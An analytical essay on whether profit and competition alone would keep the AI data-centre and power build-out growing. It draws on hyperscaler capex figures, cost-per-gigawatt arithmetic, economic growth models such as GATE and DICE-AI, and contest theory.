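# Would market forces alone keep expanding AI computing and power, and what could stop them?

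## What is being built, who pays, and what the question asks

The AI build-out is the construction of data centres, chips and power supply for artificial intelligence. It produces compute, the capacity to train AI models and run them for users (inference). Four American companies do most of the spending: Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent) and Meta. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, put their combined capital expenditure for the third quarter of 2026 at over $210 billion. Capital expenditure, or capex, is spending on long-lasting assets such as chips, buildings and power equipment.

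People who follow the build-out of AI computing and power disagree about whether market forces alone would keep it growing. One view is that profit and competition will sustain that growth unless a catastrophe or an international agreement stops it. Testing this view requires knowing where the money comes from and what it is spent on, and defining "halt" more precisely than people in the debate usually do.

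### From the chip to the customer

The supply chain begins with chip designers. Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom sell to many buyers, and Google and Amazon also design their own processors. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures many of these chips, and Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron, also Taiwanese, assemble servers around them. The buyer pays for the chip and server together, and is usually a hyperscaler or a neocloud. Hyperscalers are companies that run very large cloud data centres (the four above, plus Oracle). Neoclouds are younger firms, such as CoreWeave and Nebius, that typically borrow heavily to buy AI chips and then rent them out.

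Data centres are funded in more varied ways than the servers inside them. A hyperscaler can build the data centre itself or have others pay most of the cost. Fitzgerald notes that Meta has committed to invest 20 per cent of the expected $41 billion for projects in Louisiana and Texas, and will lease the finished sites from 2029 in Louisiana and 2028 in Texas. That leaves about $33 billion for outside investors to provide. Microsoft rents chips as well as buying them. In 2025 it signed a contract with Nebius worth nearly $20 billion that runs into the 2030s, according to *微軟資本支出低於預期！揭原因非AI投資縮手 CoreWeave、Nebius盤後重挫* (2026), a report from the Taiwanese news site udn.

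The site then needs electricity from the grid or its own generators. A local utility normally builds the line and the substation and recovers the cost through its charges. How much of that cost the data centre pays, and how much households and other firms pay, depends on the local regulator.

Customers eventually have to pay for all of this. With its third-quarter results, Amazon (2026) announced cloud agreements with customers including Salesforce, Verizon, NATO and OpenAI, which trains some of the most capable AI models. Amazon's undelivered cloud orders came to $578 billion, according to 鲍's (2026) report on the earnings call, *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*. Meta uses much of its compute itself and earns the money back largely through advertising.

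Some companies have more than one role in the chain. Nvidia sells chips to cloud companies, and Amazon lists it as a new cloud customer. Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom have indicated that they would buy up to $5 billion of Meta's shares, so suppliers would help fund a customer's purchases.

### Whose money it is

Until 2026, Alphabet and Meta paid for their construction with cash from their businesses. Alphabet's free cash flow, the cash from its operations minus its capex, turned negative in the second quarter of 2026 for the first time in its 22 years as a public company, according to CNA's *Alphabet shares fall after revenue miss, cash burn worsens* (2026). In the third quarter, Alphabet took in $42.3 billion from operations and spent $51.4 billion on capex. It raised $28.7 billion by selling notes and $12.4 billion by selling shares, according to IBTimes UK's *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock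 After Profit Miss* (2026).

A single $5.2 billion payment on an old European Commission fine equals more than half of that shortfall. Alphabet also held $265.1 billion in cash and securities at the end of the quarter, so it could have paid for the quarter's construction without raising money from investors.

Meta has less cash to spare. TradingCenter.it's *Azioni Meta, ricavi in crescita e cassa negativa* (2026) reports that it spent $34.91 billion in the third quarter and took in $32.79 billion from operations. Days after reporting those results, Meta launched a $35 billion offering of shares and convertible preferred shares, with a programme of up to $60 billion more to follow, probably from early 2027. Portfolio's *Óriási bejelentést tett a Meta* (2026), which draws on Reuters, also puts Meta's future spending commitments at about $825 billion.

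Amazon reported the highest operating margin in its history for the quarter, but its free cash flow over the preceding twelve months was negative $42.4 billion. A company can be very profitable and short of cash at once because, as TradingCenter.it explains, it pays for a data centre while building it but deducts the cost from profit over many years as depreciation.

Fitzgerald counts $62.4 billion of free cash flow for the four companies together over twelve months, down from $209.1 billion a year earlier. The group can still cover its capital spending with cash from its operations, but lenders and shareholders now supply money that sales used to supply.

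### The spending from 2024 to 2027

Fitzgerald calculates that the four companies spent 84 per cent as much in the third quarter of 2026 as in all of 2024, which puts their 2024 spending at about $250 billion. The research firm TrendForce expects nine cloud companies to spend $957 billion in 2026, 106 per cent more than in 2025, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. That implies the nine spent about $465 billion in 2025. The American four spent less than that, since the nine also include Oracle and four Chinese companies. The four companies' own guidance for 2026 added up to $720–740 billion at the end of October.

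The table gives the detail in billions of dollars. The 2025 quarter is worked back from the growth rates that Fitzgerald and udn report.

| Company | Q3 2025 | Q3 2026 | Guidance for 2026, start of year | Guidance for 2026, October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 36 | 78.7 | 200 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 24 | 51.4 | 175–185 | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | 35 | 45.2 | 140+ (estimate) | 170 |
| Meta | 19 | 34.9 | 115–135 | 135–145 |
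| Total | 114 | 210 | 640+ | 720–740 |

The companies' own forecasts support these figures. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told investors on 29 October that he still expected to spend about $220 billion, compared with $128 billion in 2025 (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). Meta (2026) forecast $130–145 billion in its July results and raised the lower end in October.

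udn attaches Microsoft's $170 billion to calendar 2027, but the company's financial year ends in June. A second udn report, *雲端三大廠喊增資本支出* (2026), puts Microsoft's spending for the first nine months of 2026 at $118.1 billion, and its finance chief, Amy Hood, expects more than $50 billion for the final quarter. Together these come to about $170 billion for 2026, which agrees with Fitzgerald's table.

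None of the four has published a total for 2027, but three expect spending to rise. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more". TheWrap's *YouTube Ad Revenue Jumps 9% in Third Quarter* (2026) quotes Alphabet's finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, as saying that capex would "increase significantly". She left the details for the next earnings call, and the figure of over $300 billion for Alphabet in udn's report does not appear in her quoted words. Hood expects Microsoft's spending to speed up in the first half of the year. For Meta, the best guide is the $825 billion of commitments and the share sales meant to help pay for them.

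Outside forecasts are higher. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies are likely to spend a trillion dollars, and TrendForce forecasts more than $1.5 trillion from the nine it covers. Both extrapolate from company plans that could still change, though contracts already signed make that harder. At the end of September, Alphabet alone had $924 billion in future purchase commitments and another $152 billion in other obligations, including leases that had not yet begun.

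Dollars are an imperfect measure of compute. Amazon's spending total also covers robots and satellites. When Jassy raised the plan by $20 billion in July, he said the main reason was higher memory chip prices, according to Boston 25 News' *Amazon delivers disappointing 3Q results and offers cautious outlook for holiday period*. Much of the increase therefore bought the same equipment at a higher price. Spending can also fall short for reasons unrelated to demand. Microsoft spent about $5 billion less than planned in the third quarter because outside suppliers delivered capacity late, and someone looking only at the total might have mistaken this for caution.

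### What one gigawatt costs

Developers describe a site's size by the power it can draw. One gigawatt (GW) is enough for about 750,000 American homes at once, according to udn, and Oracle plans to add 7 GW over the next few years. The price of a one-gigawatt site depends heavily on the chips inside. The calculation here uses a round figure of $50 billion per gigawatt, followed by a check of how much the result depends on it.

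Company accounts suggest how to divide the sum between computing equipment and everything around it. Alphabet put about 65 per cent of its third-quarter spending on technical infrastructure into servers and networking equipment, and 35 per cent into data centres. S&P Global (2026) gives a 60/40 division for Alphabet's full-year plan, but counts networking with the buildings. Microsoft, whose categories differ again, spent about 75 per cent on short-lived assets, chiefly processors, up from 50 per cent a year earlier. These are shares of company-wide spending in a given period, not of the cost of a single site, but in all three the computing equipment takes the larger share.

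With Alphabet's division, and with the useful lives it uses in its accounts, a $50 billion gigawatt works out as follows.

| Item | Purchase cost | Useful life | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, servers and networking | $32.5 billion | 6 years | $5.4 billion |
| Buildings, cooling and power equipment | $17.5 billion | 7 to 40 years | $0.4–2.5 billion |
| Electricity | none | none | $0.53 billion |
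| Total | $50 billion | | $6.4–8.4 billion |

The electricity line assumes that the site draws its full gigawatt every hour of the year. That is 8.76 million megawatt-hours, which cost about $526 million at $60 per megawatt-hour. Electricity makes up 6 to 8 per cent of the yearly total. If the gigawatt cost only $25 billion to build, the share would be 12 to 15 per cent. The table leaves out interest, staff and repairs, and including them would lower the share.

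A data-centre owner can therefore tolerate expensive power far better than having none. Tripling the price to $180 per megawatt-hour would raise the yearly cost by between an eighth and a sixth, which a business with good margins could survive. Without power, chips worth $32.5 billion would sit idle while losing about $450 million of book value a month on a six-year schedule, so five idle weeks would cost as much as a year of electricity. An owner can avoid some of that loss by ordering the chips later, but would lose the revenue they would have earned. Either way, it makes sense to pay a large premium for an earlier connection, and a shortage of connections will slow the build-out well before high power prices do.

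### Stock, flow and the meanings of "halt"

The stock of compute is all the chips installed, and the flow is the number owners add in a year. Amazon says it installs an AI chip about every 14 seconds. That is a flow of about 2.3 million chips a year if the pace holds, and it does not show how many chips Amazon already has.

When annual additions grow fast, the latest year's additions make up a large part of the stock. Suppose additions double each year, from 1 unit to 2, 4, 8 and 16. The stock after five years is 31 units, and about half of it, 16 units, arrived in the last year. If additions grow by a factor *g* each year, the latest year's share of the stock approaches 1 − 1/*g*, ignoring chips that retire. The four companies' capex grew by a factor of about 1.7 a year between 2024 and 2026. If the compute added each year had grown at the same rate, the latest year would account for about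 41 per cent of the stock.

This arithmetic matters because people use "halt" for three different events, which the words slowdown, freeze and shutdown can keep apart.

In a slowdown, owners keep adding chips, but the growth rate falls. If additions in the example stay at 16 units, the stock still rises from 31 to 47 and then to 63. A company's total compute can keep growing even after it cuts capital spending. Oracle, for example, expects its capex to peak in its 2027 and 2028 financial years and fall in 2029, with total capacity above 10 GW by the end of 2028.

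In a freeze, the stock of chips stops growing, but installed chips keep working. Most of them are fairly new because the stock has been doubling for years. If chips last six years and none are replaced, about three quarters would still be running four years into the freeze. Owners would also get more out of the chips they have. Meta, for example, expects to improve the cost efficiency of its Muse model more than tenfold within a year, so AI use could keep rising for some time on a fixed number of chips.

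A shutdown means that owners switch off chips they already have. Commercial pressure is unlikely to cause one on a large scale. Switching off a gigawatt of capacity saves electricity and upkeep but recovers none of the $50 billion the owner paid for it. Even after a crash in AI investment, somebody (perhaps a creditor who bought the site cheaply) would have reason to run the chips as long as customers paid more than those running costs. A government order, physical damage or a loss of power would be a more likely cause.

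### The claim

The claim is that if no catastrophe strikes and no international agreement restrains compute, profit and competition alone will keep the build-out growing. If that is true and growth ends, at least one of those two things must have happened. But the claim doesn't imply that every catastrophe or agreement would be enough to end growth, which would need separate evidence.

The claim that AI computing and power will keep growing can mean two things. The weaker version is that the total stock keeps rising, which only a freeze or a shutdown would disprove. The stronger version is that the amount added each year also keeps rising, which a few years of flat spending would disprove. The claim also needs a time limit, because nothing physical grows forever. The companies' own statements give some guidance up to 2028 and very little after that.

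"Catastrophe" also needs a definition. It should include a war, a pandemic or a disaster caused by AI, but not a collapse in technology shares, however severe. A crash would come from the same market whose staying power is in question, so counting it as a catastrophe would make the claim true by definition.

Defined this way, the claim leaves out at least three things that could stop construction. The first is a lack of funding. Three of the four largest spenders had negative free cash flow in the third quarter of 2026, and investors could refuse to cover the gap or demand too high a return. The second is a shortage of chips, memory or grid connections, which Microsoft's late deliveries suggest on a small scale. The third is domestic politics, since even without a treaty, a state legislature could ban new data centres or a county could refuse permits. If any of these stopped additions in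 a world without catastrophe or agreement, the claim would be false.

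## The case that profit alone would push the build-out to physical limits

According to *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025), workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year. TrendForce forecasts that nine cloud companies will spend about a fiftieth of that in 2026. People who think profit alone could carry the build-out much further start from this gap. If compute could do a large part of the world's paid work, its owners could afford far more chips than they buy today, and would have reason to keep adding them until the next chip earned no more than it cost. How much they would build before reaching that point depends on how much of the work AI can do and how fast the price of that work falls.

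### What a brain's worth of compute could earn

Carl Shulman, an independent researcher, set out the argument at length in a 2024 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*. He begins with energy. About 200 million gigawatts of sunlight reach the top of the atmosphere, while humanity uses around 10,000 gigawatts of power. Shulman supposes that a future economy captures 5 or 10 per cent of the sunlight, which he takes to be a million watts per person. If computers became as efficient as the human brain, which runs on about 20 watts, that power could run the equivalent of 50,000 brains for every person.

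He then puts a price on their work. Millions of Americans earn more than $100 an hour. A machine doesn't sleep, so it can work all 8,760 hours of the year, earning $876,000 at that rate. Multiplied by 50,000, that is $43.8 billion a year per person. Shulman says "more than $50 billion", apparently because he rounds $876,000 up to a million. His inputs can also support the higher figure, because five per cent of the sunlight, shared among 8 billion people, is 1.25 million watts each, enough for 62,500 brains and about $55 billion a year.

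Nobody would earn these sums, because they are based on today's wages, and Shulman expects the price of a lawyer's or doctor's time to plummet once machines can do the same work in bulk. The calculation shows how much work the energy could support, and he uses it to argue that the economy is nowhere near its physical limits.

His figures for a single chip matter more to an investor. An Nvidia H100, a leading AI chip at the time, cost about $30,000. Shulman thinks it performs roughly as many operations per second as a brain, though with less memory. If it could do the work of someone paid $100 an hour, it would earn back its price in 300 hours, or less than two weeks running nonstop. If the job took ten chips, they would earn back their price in about four months. A hundred chips would take nearly three and a half years, more than half the six-year life that Alphabet assumes for its servers.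 So the investment could still be profitable if the comparison with the brain were off by a factor of ten, but a hundredfold error would leave little room for profit.

Today's chips also use far more power than a brain. *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, part of *Situational Awareness* (2024) by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, cites an estimate of 1,400 watts per H100, including cooling and networking, which is 70 times the brain's 20 watts. A one-gigawatt site could run about 714,000 such chips. If the site costs $6.4–8.4 billion a year, as calculated earlier, each chip has to earn $1.02–1.34 an hour to cover that cost, excluding interest, staff and repairs.

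If one chip could replace one skilled worker, the price of that work could fall by almost 99 per cent before the chip's owner lost money. Competition would probably push the price a long way towards that floor, and customers would get most of the benefit. Companies would still have a reason to add chips until the price reached it.

Today's economy couldn't afford to build to the physical limit. Five per cent of the sunlight reaching Earth is 10 million gigawatts. At $50 billion per gigawatt, building data centres to use that much power would cost about 5,000 years of current world output. Compute could only approach that scale if it first made the economy vastly larger, or if construction became vastly cheaper. Shulman expects both, because AI would also run the factories and robots that make more chips, power equipment and robots. He thinks it more likely than not that such a transition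 will clearly begin within 20 years.

### Why growth is not faster already

Computing power has grown enormously for decades without a matching rise in economic growth. Shulman argues that this is because computers could do only a small share of the economy's tasks. They replaced the clerks who once did arithmetic by hand, and the world now does billions of times more arithmetic. But each extra calculation is worth little when the work around it hasn't sped up.

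He estimates that doubling the amount of compute has historically brought "maybe one-fifth of a doubling" in the computer industry's revenue. He expects this to rise to a full doubling or more as AI learns to do more kinds of work.

| Compute multiplied by | Revenue multiplied by, exponent 0.2 | Revenue multiplied by, exponent 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.15 | 2 |
| 10 | 1.6 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1,000 |

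With the historical exponent, each doubling of compute cuts revenue per unit of compute by 43 per cent, so owners can keep expanding only if chips get cheaper about as quickly. With an exponent of one, total revenue grows in proportion to compute. Each chip would then bring in as much revenue as it does now even if there were a thousand times more chips, so owners would have no reason to stop expanding because of falling revenue per chip.

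The build-out could remain profitable with an exponent well below one, because the hardware keeps improving. Aschenbrenner puts the growth in computation per dollar at roughly 35 per cent a year. If compute doubled every year and hardware improved at that rate, spending would rise by about 48 per cent a year. Revenue would keep pace if the exponent were about 0.57. That is nearly three times Shulman's historical figure, but it requires much less than the full replacement of human labour.

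Shulman also points out how little compute there has been until recently. Even 10 million H100s a year, if each counts as one brain, would add only 0.125 per cent to the 8 billion human brains already at work. That would explain why the effect has been hard to see in growth figures, but it doesn't show that the exponent is now rising. His one-fifth is a rough historical estimate, and he infers the rise to one from what he thinks AI will be able to do.

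### Train once, deploy many

Once a company has trained an AI model, it can run as many copies as it has chips for, whereas an employer who pays to train a doctor gets only one doctor. Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, argues that this gives AI increasing returns to scale, meaning that twice the compute can produce more than twice the output.

The argument assumes that running twice as many copies of a model doubles the output, and that a better-trained model needs less compute to do the same work. Output is then proportional to *I* × *T*^*c*, where *I* is the compute used for inference, *T* is the compute used for training, and *c* measures how well one can substitute for the other. Epoch AI's earlier work suggests that *c* is around 1, with a lot of uncertainty.

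Suppose a company uses 10²⁶ operations for training and the same number for inference. Doubling inference alone doubles its output. Doubling training alone also doubles it if *c* is 1, because each copy of the model gets twice as much done. If the company doubles both, it uses twice the total compute and produces four times as much. If *c* is 0.5, it still produces 2.8 times as much.

Extra training can replace inference, or the reverse, over a few factors of ten at most. Each task also requires some minimum amount of computation, so the gains from further training eventually run out.

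Falling prices can cancel the gains much sooner. If output quadruples and its price halves, revenue doubles, which matches the growth in compute and gives Shulman's exponent of one. If the price falls by 71 per cent, revenue rises by only 15 per cent, which is the historical pattern he describes. Increasing returns make AI output cheap to expand, but whether expanding is profitable depends on how much more customers will buy at a lower price.

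Epoch AI also considers an economy in which AI systems make chips and put all their output into making more chips. If *c* is 1, each doubling of the chip stock eventually doubles the growth rate, so growth keeps speeding up. The example leaves out chip wear and replacement, and it has no customers, so it is weak evidence of what investors would do.

### From cheap labour to explosive growth

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) review the wider economic case in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*. They define explosive growth as a rise in world output of more than 30 per cent in a year, and give three ways AI might cause it.

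The first is a feedback loop between output and research. In ordinary growth models, people are the one input that investment can't quickly increase. If AI can do their work, then more output buys more workers and researchers, who produce still more output. Ideas get harder to find over time, which weakens the loop. Erdil and Besiroglu use an estimate of that effect for the US economy and find that growth still accelerates if doubling all the machines and AI workers raises output by more than about 60 per cent (that is, if output rises with capital to a power above 0.68).

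Their second argument is that growth in the AI workforce could be enough to make output grow very fast, even if technology did not improve. They estimate that enough hardware to match one brain costs about $15,000. In their model, output grows by more than 30 per cent a year if each AI worker costs no more than $150,000 × *s*^(10/7), where *s* is the share of output that people save and invest. At $15,000 per worker, that share has to be at least about 20 per cent, which is normal for a Western country.

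The result depends heavily on the cost per worker. At $30,000, the economy would have to save about 32 per cent of its output, and at $150,000, all of it. The formula also assumes that AI hardware loses much less than 30 per cent of its capacity each year, which is optimistic. Epoch AI's later model uses 30 per cent.

The third argument is that a burst of automation over a few years could raise output sharply, even if growth then slowed. Erdil and Besiroglu weigh all three arguments against nine objections and put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. They warn against placing much confidence in that estimate.

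### GATE and the investment it calls optimal

Those calculations mostly take investment as given. In Epoch AI's *GATE* model (2025), investment depends on expected returns. The model has three connected parts.

The first part of the model turns money into compute. Spending buys chips and pays for research into better hardware and software. Better hardware improves only chips bought later, while better software gets more out of every chip already running. Ben Golub, who reviewed the model, praised this distinction as true to the industry. In the model, chips lose 30 per cent of their capacity each year through wear and obsolescence, and expanding quickly costs more than expanding slowly. The model also caps useful compute at a level based on how much heat the Earth can shed.

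The second part turns compute into automation. Each tenfold increase in training compute lets AI do the same additional share of the economy's tasks, until it can do all of them. If going from the first new task to the last takes five tenfold increases, each one adds a fifth of the tasks AI couldn't do at the start. "Digital workers" use any compute left over from training to do the tasks AI can already do.

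The third part combines people, digital workers and other capital to produce the world's output. An imaginary planner divides that output among consumption, chips, research and other investment to maximize people's benefit from consumption over time, giving less weight to the distant future.

Potlogea and Ho report that the planner's optimal investment for 2025 is $25 trillion, or 24 per cent of world output. Three months earlier, Epoch AI's announcement of *GATE* (2025) gave nearly $20 trillion for the default settings and described that result as unrealistic.

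This is mostly because the wage bill is so large. If spending $25 trillion automated half the world's paid work one year sooner, it would save work worth $25 trillion at today's wages. The case for spending so much at once also depends partly on the assumptions that the planner knows enough compute will eventually automate every task, and that software can replace workers even in jobs that would really need a robot.

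Potlogea and Ho also tested more cautious assumptions. First they had the planner ignore much of the benefit that AI research brings to others, as a private company might. That barely changed investment in the first year. Then they added an even chance that AI could never automate more than 30 per cent of tasks. With both changes, optimal investment fell to around 15 per cent of world output, still about 16 times what the nine cloud companies expect to spend in 2026.

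This is weak evidence about what profit would do, because the planner counts every benefit to the public, while a company counts only what customers pay it. A company must also worry that a rival will copy its work or undercut its prices. Potlogea and Ho admit that they can't identify the main reason actual spending differs from the model's, and that investors may see something the model leaves out. They still take the result as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI.

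The growth forecasts also warrant caution. With its default settings, GATE projects that the world economy will grow by 23 per cent in 2027. Potlogea and Ho consider that extremely unlikely, and the hosts of the podcast episode *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* reacted with disbelief.

### A much lower path in DICE-AI

Ye, Tol and Wang (2026), in *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows*, also calculated an optimal level of AI investment and got far smaller numbers. Their model, DICE-AI, adds an AI sector to DICE, a well-known model of the economy and the climate. They consider one future in which AI affects growth about as much as earlier information technology did, and another in which it resembles a new industrial revolution.

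| Model and assumptions | Year | Optimal AI investment, share of output |
|---|---|---|
| GATE, default | 2025 | 24% |
| GATE, with ignored research benefits and uncertainty | 2025 | about 15% |
| DICE-AI, modest AI, weak climate policy | 2050 | 2.0% |
| DICE-AI, modest AI, weak climate policy | 2100 | 3.3% |
| DICE-AI, industrial revolution, weak climate policy | 2100 | 5.1% |
| DICE-AI, industrial revolution, warming held to 2°C | 2100 | 12.7% |

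The difference comes mainly from what each model assumes AI can do. In the modest scenario, income per person grows by 2.1 per cent a year in 2100, compared with 1.8 per cent without AI. Even in the industrial revolution scenario, growth reaches only 4.1 per cent. GATE's planner expects AI to take over all human work within decades and spends accordingly.

Climate policy raises the optimal share because warming damages the economy and reduces the future return on AI. In the modest future, the optimal share first falls and then rises, so it can be higher in earlier years than in 2050.

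These results fit the weaker version of the claim better than the stronger one. If the economy grows and AI investment takes a steady or rising share of it, annual spending can keep increasing for the rest of the century, but it can't keep doubling. Two per cent of today's world output is about $2 trillion, and TrendForce forecasts that the nine cloud companies will spend more than three quarters of that in 2027. If AI turns out like earlier information technology, investment at the current pace could exceed a sensible level within a few years. DICE-AI, like GATE, relies on a planner, and profit-seeking companies could invest more or less than the planner's optimum.

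### Aschenbrenner's forecasts

In 2024, Aschenbrenner predicted that growing revenue from AI would draw in ever larger investments, with total spending roughly doubling each year. The table compares three of his forecasts with the situation in autumn 2026.

| Forecast in 2024 | Position in autumn 2026 | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| About $500 billion of AI investment in 2026 | $720–740 billion planned by four companies, $957 billion expected from nine, including some non-AI spending | Met, and probably too low |
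| Over $1 trillion a year by 2027 | Forecasts of $1 trillion from four companies and over $1.5 trillion from nine | On course, but not yet due |
| $100 billion AI run rate at a company like Google or Microsoft by about 2026 | OpenAI reportedly near $70 billion | Not confirmed |

The first forecast holds up even though some of the spending is not for AI. If about 70 per cent of the four American companies' 2026 spending were for AI, they alone would reach the $500 billion he forecast for the whole world. TrendForce also expects growth in 2026 close to the doubling he assumed.

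The revenue forecast is harder to judge. Aschenbrenner extrapolated from OpenAI's sales, which were doubling about every six months, and assumed a run rate of $10 billion in early 2025. At that pace, the run rate would reach $100 billion in about 20 months, which is autumn 2026, later than the mid-2026 date he gave. Axios, citing unnamed sources in *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (2026), put the company somewhat below that path at the end of September. OpenAI is also much smaller than the technology giants he had in mind, so its revenue can't show whether the forecast is right for them.

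He was therefore more accurate about the spending than about the sales that were supposed to justify it, though he did expect investment to run ahead of revenue, because companies have to order chips and build sites years before customers use them. The record supports his view that companies would commit money on this scale. But his later forecasts of $2 trillion a year in 2028 and $8 trillion in 2030 (about 8 per cent of today's world output) depend on whether companies will earn that money back.

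### Work that stays with people

Some tasks may remain hard to automate for a long time. As machines make everything else cheaper, those tasks take up a growing share of the economy and limit growth in total output. Economists call this the Baumol effect. It also means that sectors that have already become very productive contribute less to growth. Farms became far more productive, food became cheap, and further gains in farming now add little to overall output.

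GATE includes this effect. The table below uses GATE's formula to show how many times larger the economy's combined labour input could become in the extreme case where AI supplies unlimited amounts of the work it can do and people do the rest. The figures use GATE's default value for how easily one task can replace another.

| Share of tasks AI can do | If replaced workers can't change tasks | If they move to the remaining tasks |
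|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.7 | 2.5 |
| 50% | 2.9 | 5.8 |
| 90% | 35 | 345 |

If automation stopped at 30 per cent of tasks, the labour input could grow by no more than two and a half times, however many chips anyone built. If it took five years to reach that level, the labour input would grow by about 20 per cent a year and then hardly at all. Extra compute for the same tasks would then be almost worthless, and the build-out would stop growing for economic reasons long before it reached a physical limit. If automation reached 90 per cent of tasks, the ceiling would be so high that it would hardly matter for decades.

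Potlogea and Ho think sceptics overrate the Baumol effect. Their simulations show world output growing by 12 per cent a year once AI can do 40 per cent of tasks, even when investors are uncertain, research benefits are ignored and workers can't change tasks. They contrast this with the economist Daron Acemoglu's forecast that AI will add less than 2 per cent to US output over ten years.

Shulman replies that many objections assume AI will fail at jobs that people can learn. When economists tell him that growth would still need managers, marketers or entrepreneurs, he answers that an AI able to learn any human job could learn those too. He says people could do physical work under the direction of AI systems until factories had built enough robots. He adds that if a sector's share of the economy rose from 1 per cent to 99 per cent because everything else had become abundant, people would already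 be vastly richer.

This is a good answer if AI can learn every job. But it doesn't help an investor in 2026 predict whether automation will stop at 30 per cent or continue to 90, and the value of the next data centre depends heavily on that.

### The cost of building quickly

A chip factory takes about 1.6 to 2.2 years to go from the start of construction to production, according to *GATE*, and its machines come from a few specialised suppliers. The model represents these constraints with a cost that rises faster than the rate of expansion. If the exponent in its cost formula is 3 and the scaling factor is 1, adding 10 per cent to the stock of compute in a year costs about 10 per cent more per unit than the basic price. Doubling the stock costs 2.3 times the basic price per unit, and quadrupling it costs seven times as much. The higher memory chip prices that pushed up Amazon's spending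 plan are a mild example of this problem.

Shulman thinks buyers could absorb such costs if AI replaced skilled workers. TSMC had revenue of about $70 billion in 2022 and owned plant and equipment worth about $100 billion. Charging customers for all of it in one year would multiply TSMC's prices by about 2.4. Even if the price of a finished chip rose by the same factor, to about $73,000, a chip earning $100 an hour would pay for itself in a month.

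Shulman also argues that suppliers could expand much faster, but hold back because a factory is a large bet on future demand and many chipmakers have gone bankrupt after building too much. In 2023 TSMC said AI chips made up 6 per cent of its revenue and forecast that their share would reach the teens within five years. Shulman thought that forecast too low. He expects TSMC and its suppliers to build faster if demand becomes more certain and AI systems supply the engineering skills that are now scarce.

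But the suppliers' caution is itself a judgement about profit. A chipmaker that has been through earlier busts can reasonably refuse to build for demand that its customers only hope for, because it wants to avoid losses. This caution is more likely to slow the build-out than to stop it, since whoever adds capacity can also profit from the high prices of scarce chips.

### Permits and havens

Rich countries often make it hard to build homes, factories and power plants. Local rules have pushed housing prices in New York and San Francisco to several times the cost of construction, and safety rules have made nuclear power uncompetitive in many places. Rules could also make data centres hard to build.

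Shulman answers that some government would always want the business. China and Dubai have built cities at great speed, and the United Arab Emirates has deliberately attracted industries other than oil. He expects a country like the Emirates to allow the build-out if doing so could multiply its income many times. Other countries would then see the gains and might relax their own rules.

He thinks nuclear power is a poor comparison because a country that welcomed it gained only somewhat cheaper electricity. France could build plenty of reactors but couldn't supply the world from them. A country full of data centres could sell their output almost anywhere, so one country willing to host them could capture much more of the value.

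The argument is strong when a county refuses a permit or a state bans new sites, because developers could build elsewhere, though later and at higher cost. It is weaker against controls on chips. A haven needs processors that mostly come from TSMC, and TSMC needs advanced lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Shulman notes that the United States and its partners already restrict exports of advanced chips. A few governments could therefore keep a haven from getting the equipment, although Erdil and Besiroglu think that holding back AI-driven growth would generally take lasting global coordination.

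Shulman expects governments to face financial pressure against a slowdown, but he thinks the strongest pressure would be military, because a country that slowed down could end up helpless against one that didn't.

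## The case that rivalry between firms and states drives the spending

A company that stops buying chips may lose customers to one that keeps buying, even if both would earn more by buying fewer. People who see rivalry as the main force behind the build-out think fear of losing customers can push spending well above the level that would maximise the companies' combined profit. Governments have a similar worry about each other, and some now fund data centres, speed up permits or decide who may buy chips. The claim that profit and competition will keep the build-out growing covers rivalry between companies, which is a market force, but not rivalry between governments.

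### A contest for a prize

Economists study this kind of spending with a model called a contest. Corchón, in *The theory of contests*, sets out the standard version. A number of firms, *n*, compete for a prize worth *V*. Each firm *i* spends an amount *G*ᵢ, and its chance of winning equals its share of everyone's spending, *S*. (The model works equally well if the firms divide the prize in those shares.) Nobody gets their money back, so firm *i* expects a profit of

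(*G*ᵢ / *S*) × *V* − *G*ᵢ

An extra dollar raises the firm's share, but by less and less as its spending grows. The firm stops when the last dollar adds exactly one dollar to its expected winnings, which happens when *V*(*S* − *G*ᵢ)/*S*² = 1. If the firms are identical, they all spend the same amount *G*, so *S* = *nG*. Substituting this gives

*G* = *V*(*n* − 1)/*n*² for each firm, and *V*(*n* − 1)/*n* for all of them together.

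With four firms and a $1 trillion prize, each firm spends $187.5 billion for a one-in-four chance of winning and expects a profit of $62.5 billion. A firm that halved its spending while the others kept theirs the same would save $94 billion but lose $107 billion in expected winnings. So no firm cuts, although all four would be richer if they all cut together.

| Firms competing for $1 trillion | Each spends | All spend | Combined profit |
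|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | almost nothing | almost nothing | about $1 trillion |
| 2 | $250 billion | $500 billion | $500 billion |
| 4 | $187.5 billion | $750 billion | $250 billion |
| 10 | $90 billion | $900 billion | $100 billion |

The single firm spends almost nothing because the prize is fixed and it has no rivals. That exaggerates the effect of rivalry. Real data centres produce something that customers pay for, so a fairer comparison lets revenue grow with spending. Suppose quadrupling total spending doubles total revenue, and each firm's share of revenue equals its share of spending. Four rivals would then together spend about three times as much as a single firm in the same market. If the four spent a total of $750 billion, the single firm would spend $245 billion and earn more than twice their combined profit. The rivals overspend because each counts revenue taken from the others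 as a gain.

Spending rises further when a small lead brings a large reward. *From Monopoly to Competition* (2021) gives a formula for contests in which the chance of winning depends on spending raised to some power. With four firms, increasing the power from 1 to 1.2 raises total spending on the $1 trillion prize from $750 billion to $900 billion. At a power of 4/3, the firms together spend as much as the prize is worth and expect no profit.

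The basic model also assumes that firms choose their spending simultaneously, but the big technology companies announce their plans every quarter and can respond to each other. According to *Optimal Sequential Contests* (2018), when five to ten firms choose in turn, their combined spending comes very close to the full value of the prize. Firms that choose simultaneously get that close only if there are a great many of them.

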